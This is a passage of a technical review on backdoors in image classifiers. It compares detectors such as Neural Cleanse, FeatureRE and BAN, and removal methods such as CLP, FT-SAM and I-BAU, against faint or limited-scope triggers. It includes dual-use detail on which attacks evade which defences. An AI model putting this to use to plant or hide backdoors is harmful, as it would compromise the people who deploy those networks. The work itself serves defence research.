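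The search can detect a backdoor without recovering the attacker's own trigger. For a BadNets patch of 16 pixels on traffic signs, it found a similar patch of size 14.7 in the same place. For a Trojaning patch of 3,481 pixels, it found a mask of size 311 in a different part of the image, which also excited the neurons that respond most to the original trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that tying a backdoor to particular neurons lets a wider range of patterns activate it. If so, optimising a trigger to excite a neuron makes the backdoor easier to find, because the defender needs to find only one of these patterns.

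### Did faint triggers evade it?

In their abstract, Li and colleagues argue that their triggers can thwart Neural Cleanse and a related detector, TABOR, but their experimental results with Neural Cleanse are more mixed. They used a traffic-sign network with 43 classes and varied the scope of the backdoor. Each cell of the table lists the classes that Neural Cleanse flagged.

| Scope of the backdoor | Hidden text | L2 trigger | L0 trigger | L∞ trigger |
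|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes to class 28 | not tested | 28 | 0, 28 | 11, 28 |
| Class 4 to class 7 only | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| A separate trigger for every class | none | none | none | none |

When the triggers worked on images of every class, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target for all three types (L2, L∞ and L0). With the L2 trigger it flagged no other class, whereas with a visible 4 × 4 patch it also flagged two wrong ones. The L2 trigger had a norm of 1 and the L∞ trigger a norm of 0.1, both among the faintest that Li and colleagues tested, so faintness alone did not protect them from detection. The L0 trigger had a size of 16, well above their usual range of 1 to 5.

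Neural Cleanse missed the target class when the backdoor affected only one source class. For each candidate target class, it looks for a single change that sends images of all classes to that target. In a model with 43 classes, a trigger that works only on class 4 has little effect on images from the 41 classes besides the source and target. A defender could instead search every pair of source and target classes, but that would require 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches.

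Neural Cleanse still flagged classes in all four of these networks. A customer who rejects any network with a flagged class would have rejected them, though for the wrong reason. Classes 0, 1 and 2 may be easy to reach in any network trained on these signs. Li and colleagues do not report the result for a clean network, which would show whether the flags were related to the backdoor.

The backdoors with a trigger for every class did escape detection, with highest anomaly indices between 1.22 and 1.80. An anomaly index only compares classes with each other, and Wang, Yao and colleagues explicitly assume that most classes have no backdoor. If the seven masks in the example had sizes of 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 24, all of them would be suspiciously small, but the smallest would have an index of only 1.0. To notice the problem, the defender would need to know how large a clean network's masks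 are.

This last experiment may also contain a reporting mistake. For the L0 and L∞ triggers, clean accuracy and attack success rate match those of the universal backdoors to four digits, although one set of networks had a single backdoor and the other had 43.

Whether the backdoor was detected therefore depended on its scope. Its trigger's faintness may also have helped it evade detection, but Li and colleagues did not run the same tests with visible patches, which would be needed to establish this. They also report no experiment with TABOR, which adds further penalties to Neural Cleanse's search to rule out oversized and cluttered masks.

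#### Why faintness could still matter

The L1 penalty on the mask favours patches over faint changes to a whole image. To raise a mid-grey pixel of value 0.5 by 8/255, a mask with a white pattern needs a value of about 0.063. Doing this to all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image gives a mask of size 64, four times that of a 16-pixel patch. The backdoor therefore ensures only that a mask of about this size exists, and it may not stand out from the masks for other classes. A fixed mask also cannot add the same amount to every image, because the change depends on the value of the pixel it covers. The search may still find a smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor, which would explain why it detected the universal triggers.

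Gao and colleagues found that SIBA, the attack that limits both how many pixels change and how much they change, escaped detection, as the anomaly index of their backdoored networks stayed below 2. The calculation above suggests that SIBA should be easy to find, because its 100 altered pixels correspond to a mask of about 6.3, which is less than that of a nine-pixel patch. Gao and colleagues think the search failed to locate the few pixels that mattered.

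Another possibility is that the target class was not unusual. Gao and colleagues computed the trigger on an honestly trained network, where similar patterns may exist for other classes. Starting the search from the real trigger would help separate the two explanations. If the mask stayed small and the index rose above 2, the original search had missed the trigger. If the mask stayed small but the index did not rise, the other classes had small masks as well.

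### Checking inputs instead of the model

A detector can also check each image the deployed system receives for a trigger. It has only one chance per image, but it does not need to guess the target class. Three such detectors rely on properties that visible patches tend to have.

STRIP blends the incoming image with several other images and records the prediction for each blend. The prediction for a clean image usually changes with the images blended in. A strong trigger keeps producing the target class, so consistently confident predictions are suspicious. STRIP measures confidence by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the *p* are the class probabilities. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of ten classes has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.11 bits.

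Li and colleagues argue that STRIP would miss their triggers because blending images destroys them, but they did not test this. The argument is plausible because an equal blend of two images halves the trigger, so a change of 8/255 becomes 4/255, and the other image adds much larger changes. Text hidden in the lowest bits is even more fragile, because averaging two pixel values scrambles those bits. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on SIBA and found that the entropies of triggered and clean images overlapped, which fits the argument but concerns a different trigger.

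Scale-Up multiplies all the pixel values in an image and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. Images with a trigger tend to keep their label more often than clean ones. A black-and-white patch survives the multiplication because black stays at 0 and white stays at the maximum, but a faint trigger may disappear. For example, if a trigger raises a pixel value from 90 to 98 and the defender triples the values, both results exceed the limit of 255 and are capped there, which removes the difference.

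Gao and colleagues tested Scale-Up on SIBA, using five scaled copies of each image. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, the probability that the detector assigns a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen triggered image than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Dataset and network | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
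| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 58.2% | 20.7% | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 40.3% | 21.4% | 0.64 |
| VGGFace2, ResNet-18 | 2.2% | 8.6% | 0.44 |
| VGGFace2, VGG-16 | 3.0% | 8.3% | 0.46 |

Scale-Up caught more than half of the triggered images in one of the four cases, but it also rejected a fifth of the clean ones. On the face photographs it did worse than guessing. Gao and colleagues state that SIBA's average success rate remained above 70%, but this figure is the share of triggered images that Scale-Up missed, whether or not the attack worked on them. The average also hides the difference between the datasets, as Scale-Up missed 42% and 60% of triggered images in the CIFAR-10 cases and about 97% on the faces.

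SentiNet looks for the part of an image that most influenced the prediction. It uses Grad-CAM, which maps the important regions using gradients from the network's last layers. A sticker used as a trigger appears on this map as a compact bright spot. Gao and colleagues examined maps for some SIBA images and saw nothing that revealed the trigger, which is spread over many pixels. They give examples rather than a detection rate, so the result is only preliminary.

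### Searching among activations

Later inversion methods do not assume that the trigger is a small patch. A small mask cannot reproduce the trigger in *WaNet*, which moves pixels throughout the image. But such a trigger must still change the activations from which the network computes its scores, so a defender can look for it in those activations.

#### FeatureRE

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) observed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that a backdoor tends to set a small group of activations to similar values whatever else the image contains. Their detector, FeatureRE, searches for these activations. Suppose a network condenses each image into three features, and its trigger always sets the third to 6. The features of triggered images, such as (2, 1, 6) and (0, 5, 6), then all lie on one plane. If the defender replaces the third feature of clean images with 6 and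 gets the target class every time, the network probably has a backdoor.

In practice, the defender knows neither the features nor their values. FeatureRE divides the network after its last convolutional layer into a part *A*, which computes the features, and a part *B*, which turns them into class scores. It then trains an additional network *F* that alters images, and looks for a feature mask *m* that minimises

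L(*B*((1 − *m*)·*a* + *m*·*t*), candidate class)

Here *a* stands for the features of a clean image, and *t* for the average features of images altered by *F*. Unlike the mask of Neural Cleanse, *m* selects features, so *F* may change the whole picture. Without further limits, the search could choose values that no image would produce, or replace so many features that any class became reachable. FeatureRE therefore imposes three conditions:

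- The altered images must stay close to the originals, as measured by the mean squared difference.
- The selected features must have nearly the same values in all the altered images.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

FeatureRE flags a class if the replacement makes the network assign more than 80% of the clean images to that class. With ten clean images per class, it identified 18 of 20 *WaNet* networks trained on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. Its average accuracy across the main comparisons was 93%. Wang, Mei and colleagues also tested it on ISSBA, an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each photograph. FeatureRE found four of five backdoored networks and raised no false alarms among five clean ones. This result is encouraging, but ten networks are too few to measure a detection rate.

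FeatureRE searches through pairs of source and target classes, which should also help against backdoors of limited scope. In a test where the trigger moved each class to the next one in the list, it found nine of ten backdoored networks. But that trigger was visible, so the test does not cover triggers that are both faint and limited in scope, like those Li and colleagues used.

An attacker who controls training can make the backdoor harder to detect. Wang, Mei and colleagues added a term to the training loss that discourages the network from separating backdoor features from ordinary ones. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The term also lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a customer might notice.

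#### Unicorn and BTI-DBF

Unicorn (2023) extends the search beyond pixels and features. It learns a reversible transformation of the input and looks for a trigger in the transformed version. It can therefore represent triggers, such as a reduction in the number of colours, that are complicated as pixel changes but simple in another form.

BTI-DBF (2024) avoids searching one class after another. It begins by separating the features that the network needs for correct answers from the rest. For features *g*(*x*) and final layer *h*, it looks for a mask that minimises

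L(*h*(*m*·*g*(*x*)), *y*) − L(*h*((1 − *m*)·*g*(*x*)), *y*)

where *y* is the correct label. The features inside the mask should give the right answer, and those outside it should give a wrong one. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter images so that the features outside the mask change as much as possible while those inside it stay the same.

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) identified a flaw in this separation. Nothing limits the size of the mask, so it can grow to include almost every feature. The features inside then classify well and those outside contain no information, even though the search has not separated anything. Adding a penalty on the mask's size raised the number of backdoored networks that BTI-DBF detected from 0 to 20 out of 20 for a blended-in picture, from 5 to 18 for BadNets and from 7 to 18 for *WaNet*.

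#### BAN

Xu and colleagues also built their own detector, BAN, which perturbs the network's neurons instead of the image. Earlier work on pruning had found that small changes to a backdoored network's neurons can make it predict the target class without a trigger. BAN multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen within a set limit to maximise the loss on clean images. With a limit of 0.1, for example, each weight could grow or shrink by up to 10%.

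The resulting errors spread over many classes in a clean network but tend to fall on the target class in a backdoored one, because the path from the backdoor neurons to that class is an easy way to raise the loss. This pattern varied between runs, so Xu and colleagues combine the disturbance with the repaired feature mask. They keep only the features outside the mask and check whether the disturbed network assigns most images to one class.

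BAN needs no assumption about how the trigger looks and does not search class by class. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it took 56 seconds per network, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE.

### Comparing the detectors

Xu and colleagues tested six detectors on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they used 20 networks of each of three architectures, or 60 in total. The figures below show how many of those 60 each detector flagged. The BTI-DBF results are for its repaired version. Among the attacks, IAD computes a different pattern for each image, and Bpp reduces the number of colours.

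| Detector | Clean | BadNets | Blended picture | WaNet | IAD | Bpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| TABOR | 0 | 56 | 59 | 27 | 0 | 11 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 |
| Unicorn | 20 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 |
| BTI-DBF | 9 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 |
| BAN | 0 | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse and TABOR found nearly all the networks with a fixed trigger but none of those with IAD. FeatureRE, Unicorn and BTI-DBF did much better on IAD and Bpp, but they missed more BadNets networks than the older methods and raised false alarms. Dropping the assumption that the trigger is a small patch therefore led to these errors, which only BAN largely avoided.

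Xu and colleagues think the newer methods look for backdoor features that stand out strongly, and that those of BadNets do not. In their measurements, the features outside the mask still classified images almost correctly for BadNets, with a loss of 0.26, but not for *WaNet*, IAD and Bpp, with losses of 2.34, 2.25 and 2.80. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the losses for *WaNet* and IAD are close to 2.30, the loss of a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability. The mask was at least 90% full for both, so the features outside it may have contained too little information to classify the images. Only the loss for Bpp is clearly high enough to suggest that the remaining features pointed to a wrong class.

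These rates also depend on who runs the test. Wang, Mei and colleagues reported that FeatureRE found all 20 BadNets networks and 19 of 20 IAD networks. Xu and colleagues, who also used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, reported that it found only 14 and 15. BAN's results also come from its developers, so they may be similarly favourable.

None of the attacks in the table computes its trigger under a norm limit, so the results provide little evidence about triggers like those of Li and colleagues or SIBA. In 2025, Xu and Koffas ran a more direct test, combining a trigger limited to 8/255 with changes to the weights that hide the backdoor. They did not test BAN, and none of the other five detectors in the table found more than 5 of 20 networks at any poisoning rate. Because the attack also changes the weights, the result does not show how much the faint trigger contributed.

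### Patterns that act like triggers in clean models

An inversion search can also succeed on a network that nobody has tampered with, because a single pattern of small changes may alter the predicted label of most images. A detector therefore has to test whether the pattern it finds is smaller or more effective than would be expected in a clean network.

Neural Cleanse flags a class when its mask is far enough below the median size to give an anomaly index above 2. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, this would wrongly flag about 2.3% of clean classes, or about 29 in a network with 1,283 classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues found 23 wrongly flagged classes in their backdoored network of this size but none in its clean version, so the normal distribution is a poor guide. They do not consider these false alarms a serious problem, because inputs really are easier to push into the flagged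 classes than into others. Finding such classes helps someone who wants a robust network, but not a customer who needs to know whether the supplier planted a backdoor.

The limit is harder to set for detectors that allow changes to the whole image, because a tighter limit misses some real triggers while a looser one admits more patterns that clean networks respond to. When Wang, Mei and colleagues raised the limit on how far FeatureRE may alter an image from 0.05 to 0.35, it found all 20 backdoored networks instead of 18, but it also flagged 3 of 20 clean networks instead of none. Unicorn searches the widest range of changes and had the most false alarms in the comparison. Xu and Koffas report that it tends to name every class as a target, even in networks trained only on clean data.

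False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 downloaded networks contain a backdoor. At the rates in the table, averaged over the five attacks, Unicorn would find about 40 of them but also flag about 317 clean networks, so only one alarm in nine would be correct. BAN would find 48. It flagged none of the 60 clean networks in the test, but this is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%, or 46 of the 950 clean networks. At that upper limit, nearly half of its alarms would be wrong.

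## Can a backdoor be removed without knowing its trigger?

A defender who suspects a backdoor can discard the network or try to repair it. Repair methods remove some of the network's channels or train it further, and most of them don't require knowing the attacker's trigger. A repair succeeds if the trigger stops working and clean accuracy stays close to its original level.

### Why a faint trigger can leave a strong trace

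A faint trigger barely changes the image but must change the network's activations enough to override the rest of the image, so the network must amplify it. Suppose a trigger has to change one channel's output by 10. SIBA's trigger on CIFAR-10 has an L2 norm of at most 0.54, so the channel must be able to amplify a change in the image by a factor of at least 18. The BadNets patch that Tajalli and colleagues measured has a norm of 2.84, so it needs a factor of only about 3.5.

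Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define two quantities that describe this amplification. The first is the trigger-activated change, or TAC, which is how much a channel's output changes when the trigger is added:

TAC = average over clean images *x* of ‖F(*x*) − F(*x*′)‖₂

Here F is the channel's output and *x*′ is the image *x* with the trigger. If a channel gives 0.5 and 0.7 for two clean images, and 6.5 and 5.7 for the same images with the trigger, its TAC is (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5.

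Computing TAC requires the trigger, so TAC is useful for studying backdoors but not as a defence. Xu and Koffas computed it for 512 channels near the end of several backdoored networks and found much higher values than in clean networks. For each of ten attacks, they also found a TAC threshold such that removing every channel above it disabled the backdoor and left clean accuracy high. Those backdoors therefore depended on channels that the networks mostly didn't need for classifying clean inputs.

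The second quantity is an upper bound on the channel's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the channel can magnify a difference between two images. For a channel in layer *l*, the bound is

‖*w*‖₂ · σ(*W*₁) · σ(*W*₂) · … · σ(*W*ₗ₋₁)

where *w* is the list of weights leading into the channel and σ(*W*ᵢ) is the spectral norm of layer *i*, the greatest factor by which its weights can lengthen any vector. A defender can compute this bound from the weights alone, without the trigger or any images.

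Suppose one channel has incoming weights (0.3, 0.4), with a length of 0.5, and another in the same layer has (3, 4), with a length of 5. If the earlier layers can magnify a change in the input at most fourfold, the bounds on total magnification are 2 and 20. A trigger with a norm of 0.54 can then change the first channel's output by at most 1.08 and the second's by at most 10.8. The fourfold factor applies to every channel in the layer, so the defender only needs to compare the channels' own weights.

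In a ResNet-18 network with a BadNets backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that most channels with an unusually high TAC also had an unusually high bound. The match can't be perfect, because the bound describes the worst possible input. A channel may be very sensitive to a pattern that is unrelated to the trigger and needed for ordinary classification.

### Removing channels

Pruning a channel means setting its weights to zero. Pruning methods differ mainly in how they choose the channels.

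The method from *Fine-Pruning* removes the channels that are least active on clean images, on the assumption that the trigger activates them. It stops when clean accuracy drops to a set limit, then fine-tunes the network on clean images. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested the two steps separately on CIFAR-10. When the trigger was a picture blended into the image, the attack success rate was 99.3% after pruning alone, 82.2% after fine-tuning alone, and 8.3% after both. Against a BadNets patch, fine-tuning alone was enough.

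*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* introduced ANP, a method that perturbs neurons in much the same way as the BAN detector and removes those whose perturbation changes the network's output most.

Zheng and colleagues' channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) computes an upper bound on how strongly each channel can respond to a change in the image. In each layer, it removes every channel whose own factor in that bound exceeds the layer's mean by more than *u* standard deviations. For convolutional channels, it approximates this factor by the spectral norm of the channel's weights arranged as a matrix. With *u* = 3 on CIFAR-10, CLP cut the success rate of the neuron-exciting Trojaning attack from 100% to 2.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.5%. Across seven attacks, the average success rate after pruning was 2.8%. The procedure took under three seconds on an ordinary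 processor.

This kind of threshold detects a few extreme channels more easily than many moderately sensitive ones. Suppose a share *p* of a layer's channels have the same high value and the rest have the same low value. The high ones lie √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations above the mean. With *u* = 3, CLP removes them if they make up 1% of the layer, where this distance is about 9.9, but removes none if they make up 10%, where it is exactly 3 however high their value.

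The best threshold also depends on the network. Zheng and colleagues found that values of *u* between 3 and 4 worked well in general, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. A defender with some clean images can tell when pruning starts to reduce clean accuracy, but needs the trigger to test whether the attack still works.

### Fine-tuning that moves large weights

Plain fine-tuning on clean images often fails because the network already classifies those images well. The loss is low, so its gradient is small and the weights hardly move. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a network with a blended-in trigger for 100 passes through 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data. In the last convolutional layer, most channels' weights barely changed in size. Gradients were about as small for the channels whose activations the trigger changes most (those with a high TAC) as for the others, so fine-tuning had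 no tendency to alter the backdoor in particular.

Zhu and colleagues observed that channels with a high TAC tend to have large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, therefore fine-tunes the network while disturbing large weights more than small ones. It looks for weights *w* that solve

min over *w* of max over ε of L(*w* + ε), with Σ(εᵢ/*w*ᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

L is the loss on clean images, ε is a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. Because the limit applies to each change relative to its weight, a large weight may move further. For each batch of images, FT-SAM takes two steps:

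1. Estimate the most harmful change from the gradient *g* of the loss, using εᵢ = ρ*w*ᵢ²*g*ᵢ / √Σ(*w*ⱼ*g*ⱼ)².
2. Compute the gradient again at the disturbed weights *w* + ε, and use it to update the original weights *w*.

If two weights, 3 and 0.3, both have a gradient of 1 and ρ is 0.1, the first moves by about 0.30 and the second by about 0.003. The weight that is ten times as large moves a hundred times as far. The disturbed network makes more mistakes on clean images, which increases the training gradient. Zhu and colleagues found that this gradient was larger for channels with a high TAC, and that the largest weights shrank most.

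With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, FT-SAM cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 95.7% to 2.5%, while plain fine-tuning cut it to 38.8%. With 1% of the data, or 500 images, no attack succeeded on more than 4.7% of images after FT-SAM, and clean accuracy fell by at most three percentage points. Plain fine-tuning was erratic, and against the Trojaning attack it left a success rate of 99.7% with 1% of the data, 35.5% with 5% and 99.6% with 10%.

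The defender has to choose the size of the disturbance, ρ. Zhu and colleagues set it to 2 for CIFAR-10 and to 8 for Tiny ImageNet and traffic signs. On Tiny ImageNet, the average attack success rate fell to 1.2%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 56.4% to 52.2%.

### The attacker's problem in reverse

I-BAU, a method that Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) present in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, disturbs the images instead of the weights. The defender looks for network weights θ that solve

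min over θ of max over δ of (1/*n*) Σ L(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ + δ), *y*ᵢ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ *C*

The inner search looks for the one change δ that causes the most errors when added to all *n* clean images. The defender does not know the target class, so this search raises the loss for the correct labels. The outer search trains the network to label the images correctly despite δ.

This mirrors the attacker's bilevel problem. The attacker chooses a trigger while anticipating how training will set the weights, and the defender chooses weights while anticipating which trigger would do the most harm. Like the attacker's hypergradient, the gradient for the defender's weights includes a response term, here for how δ changes with θ:

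dH/dθ = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ) · ∂H/∂δ

where H is the average loss in the formula above. The defender's version is much easier to compute, because its matrix has a row and a column for every input value instead of every weight. For a CIFAR-10 image, this means about 9.4 million entries. Zeng and colleagues approximate the response in a few steps without writing the matrix out.

If the inner search found the best δ strictly within the norm limit, ∂H/∂δ would be zero and the response would not matter. In practice the search stops early, so Zeng and colleagues keep the second term. Their formula for the response is exact only where ∂H/∂δ is zero, which is also where the term disappears, but they argue that an approximation is good enough. In their experiments, I-BAU gives steadier results over repeated runs than a simpler method that alternates between finding a perturbation and retraining. The simpler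 method also computes its perturbations differently, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of including the response.

A low norm gives an attacker little protection against this search. Zeng and colleagues set the limit *C* to 10, which allows a shift of 46 on the 0–255 scale in every value of a CIFAR-10 image. SIBA's trigger, for example, is well within that limit, although the search may find a different pattern.

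Zeng and colleagues also tested I-BAU on the L0 and L2 triggers of Li and colleagues. They poisoned 20% of the training data of a small network with six convolutional layers and gave the defender 5,000 clean images. The table shows the attack success rates. For TABOR, the defender retrains the network on correctly labelled images that carry the recovered pattern.

| Method | L0, CIFAR-10 | L2, CIFAR-10 | L0, traffic signs | L2, traffic signs |
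|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 100% | 98.9% | 74.9% | 40.5% |
| TABOR | 8.2% | 11.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| I-BAU | 9.5% | 7.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Zeng and colleagues treat about 10% on CIFAR-10 as random guessing, so both TABOR and I-BAU essentially removed these backdoors. The TABOR results contradict Li and colleagues' claim that their triggers can defeat it, at least for triggers that work on every class. I-BAU lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two percentage points. But Zeng and colleagues stopped I-BAU when clean accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective competing method, and a defender without the trigger could not identify that method.

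With fewer clean images, I-BAU still removed the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy more. Using only 100 images, it cut the success rate of a Trojaning watermark attack on CIFAR-10 to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. The theory offers little assurance with so few images. For linear classifiers, Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on the error rate for new images with the perturbation. It includes the term 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of clean images and ξ is the probability that the bound fails. For ξ = 5%, this term alone is 37 percentage points with 100 images and about 5 with 5,000.

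### Twelve attacks under nine methods

Xu and Koffas compared nine removal methods, including RNP, FST and BTI-DBF(U), on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used 12 existing attacks that poisoned 5% of the data by default. RNP makes the network unlearn some clean images and then recover, which exposes neurons that are unnecessary for ordinary classification. FST fine-tunes the network while pushing its features away from their original values. BTI-DBF(U) fine-tunes the network against the triggers that BTI-DBF recovers.

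The table gives attack success rates after removal for three of the attacks, and averages over all 12. AdvDoor uses a norm-limited trigger computed in advance.

| Method | Clean images | BadNets | WaNet | AdvDoor | Average success rate | Average loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 2,500 | 71.7% | 4.6% | 98.7% | 56.3% | 0.9 |
| ANP | 500 | 1.1% | 0.5% | 28.8% | 15.8% | 1.9 |
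| CLP | 0 | 49.0% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 22.7% | 2.0 |
| RNP | 500 | 13.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 22.7% | 3.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 500 | 44.0% | 1.0% | 68.7% | 42.7% | 2.0 |
| FT-SAM | 500 | 2.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.4% | 1.8 |
| I-BAU | 500 | 76.0% | 0.8% | 17.0% | 28.4% | 4.2 |
| FST | 500 | 13.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.7% | 2.1 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 2,500 | 13.1% | 4.9% | 100% | 38.0% | 3.4 |

For 11 of the 12 attacks, at least one of the nine methods cut the success rate below 2%. The exception was Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger draws on features of the target class, which still succeeded on 24.0% of images after FT-SAM. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure attack success, and so cannot try all nine methods and keep the best result. FT-SAM was the safest choice on this dataset. It also never lowered clean accuracy by more than three points, whereas RNP lowered it by 14 points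 for one attack.

Results for the other methods varied between research groups. After CLP, the BadNets attack succeeded 1.4% of the time in tests by Zheng and colleagues but 49.0% of the time here. After I-BAU, it succeeded 12.3% of the time in tests by Zeng and colleagues, 4.5% in those by Zhu and colleagues and 76.0% here. The groups used different networks, poisoning rates and amounts of clean data, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence that a method will work in another.

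#### Was WaNet easy to remove because it is faint?

The four pruning methods (the first four in the table) cut the success rate of *WaNet*'s nearly invisible distortion to 2.59% on average, compared with 33.90% for the visible BadNets patch. Xu and Koffas suggest that attacks like *WaNet* change the image less and so have to rely on more influential features inside the network, which makes them easier to find. The pruning methods also cut the success rates of IAD and Bpp, two other attacks that avoid a fixed visible patch, to averages of 0.8% and 7.4%.

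However, *WaNet*'s changes to the pixel values are not especially small. Gao and colleagues found that it altered almost every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, with an L∞ norm of 0.19, about six times SIBA's limit, so the need to amplify a small change may not explain this result. Another possible reason is that a smooth distortion resembles nothing the network has learned to recognise, so training has to build a separate detector, which pruning can then remove.

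The ranking also changed when Xu and Koffas tested FT-SAM, I-BAU and CLP on ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, with a different type of network, InceptionNeXt. *WaNet* kept an average success rate of 49.2%, compared with 31.0% for BadNets. CLP had almost no effect on *WaNet*, leaving its success rate at 99.8%.

### AdvDoor

Among the existing attacks in this comparison, AdvDoor has the trigger closest to one optimised under a norm limit. In the version that Xu and Koffas tested, the attacker trains a surrogate model on clean data and searches for a single pattern that pushes images of every class towards the target class. On CIFAR-10, no value in the pattern may exceed 8/255. The search is the same as SIBA's, but without the limit on the number of pixels.

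The table shows how often AdvDoor succeeded after removal. On traffic signs, the trigger's limit was 16/255.

| Dataset and network | FT-SAM | I-BAU | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.23% | 16.99% | 6.13% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 32.26% | 38.20% | 66.39% |
| ImageNet200, InceptionNeXt | 98.90% | 61.31% | 100% |

FT-SAM may have failed on ImageNet200 partly because Xu and Koffas shortened its training there to 25 passes, as the default schedule cut clean accuracy to 46.5%. However, the short schedule still cut the success rate of BadNets to 2.2% and that of WaNet to 0.7%. The type of network does not seem to be the whole explanation either. FT-SAM cut the success rate of the same kind of trigger from 96.8% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 with an InceptionNeXt network. CLP left it at 96.6% in that test, so the network may well explain CLP's failure.

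Image size may matter more, because a pattern with the same L∞ limit can combine many more small effects on a larger image. As with SIBA, part of the remaining success may also be an ordinary adversarial effect, which removing the backdoor would not eliminate. Testing the trigger on a network trained without the backdoor, before and after FT-SAM, would show how large this effect is.

A trigger that draws on existing features of the target class also requires less new amplification. The network can reuse channels that it already uses for ordinary images, and removing those would lower clean accuracy. This fits the result for Narcissus, which kept a success rate of 83.4% after FT-SAM on ImageNet200. But SSDT, an attack limited to particular source classes, also kept a success rate of 76.0%, so resistance to FT-SAM on these images is not unique to such triggers. Xu and Koffas also propose Grond,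 an attack that combines AdvDoor's kind of trigger with changes to the weights during training.

### SIBA

Gao and colleagues tested SIBA against pruning and against a defence that acts during training. In the pruning test, the defender had 20% of the clean training data and removed channels from least to most active. On CIFAR-10, the trigger kept working after the defender had removed a large share of the 512 channels. On the face photographs, its success rate fell below 80% only after the defender had removed more than 400, by which point clean accuracy had also dropped sharply.

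The SIBA paper describes only the pruning step of fine-pruning, not the fine-tuning that normally follows. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, pruning alone also failed against a visible BadNets patch, which still had a success rate of 97.2%. The SIBA result is therefore weak evidence on whether its faint trigger makes the backdoor harder to remove.

Anti-backdoor learning is for defenders who train the network themselves on data that may be poisoned. It relies on networks learning a trigger faster than ordinary features, so the loss on poisoned images drops early. The defender sets aside the images with the lowest loss and later trains the network to raise its loss on them, which should make it unlearn the trigger.

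| Dataset and network | Success rate, no defence | Success rate, with defence | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 97.60% | 22.71% | 94.06% | 88.33% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.22% | 94.00% | 92.84% | 82.41% |
| VGGFace2, ResNet-18 | 96.21% | 74.74% | 78.85% | 72.45% |
| VGGFace2, VGG-16 | 96.37% | 96.53% | 86.15% | 77.20% |

The defence worked reasonably well in only one of the four cases, and it lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points in all of them. With VGG-16, the trigger worked at least as well as it had before the defence. Gao and colleagues say the defence failed because the loss did not separate SIBA's poisoned images from clean ones. This is plausible for a faint trigger, because if the network learns the trigger slowly, the loss does not distinguish the poisoned images early in training.

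*WaNet* also shows that a backdoor can be hard to catch during training but easy to remove afterwards. When Zhu and colleagues applied anti-backdoor learning to CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of BadNets to zero but left that of *WaNet* at 93.0%. Plain fine-tuning of the finished network cut *WaNet*'s success rate to 1.3%.

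## Can a backdoor be hidden inside the network as well?

A network that responds to a faint trigger has to amplify it, and defenders can look for that amplification. A trigger that strongly excites a neuron makes the backdoor easy to learn, but it also separates images with the trigger from ordinary images in feature space, even when both have the same predicted label. Some attackers therefore change the training so that the network represents both kinds of image alike, or so that no single channel stands out.

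### Why triggered images stand apart

Suppose the penultimate layer has only two neurons and the target class's score is the sum of their activations. Ordinary images of the target class have activations of about (6, 1), and the backdoor moves images with the trigger to about (1, 7). The scores are 7 and 8, so the network gives both groups the target label, but the two groups' activations are 7.8 apart.

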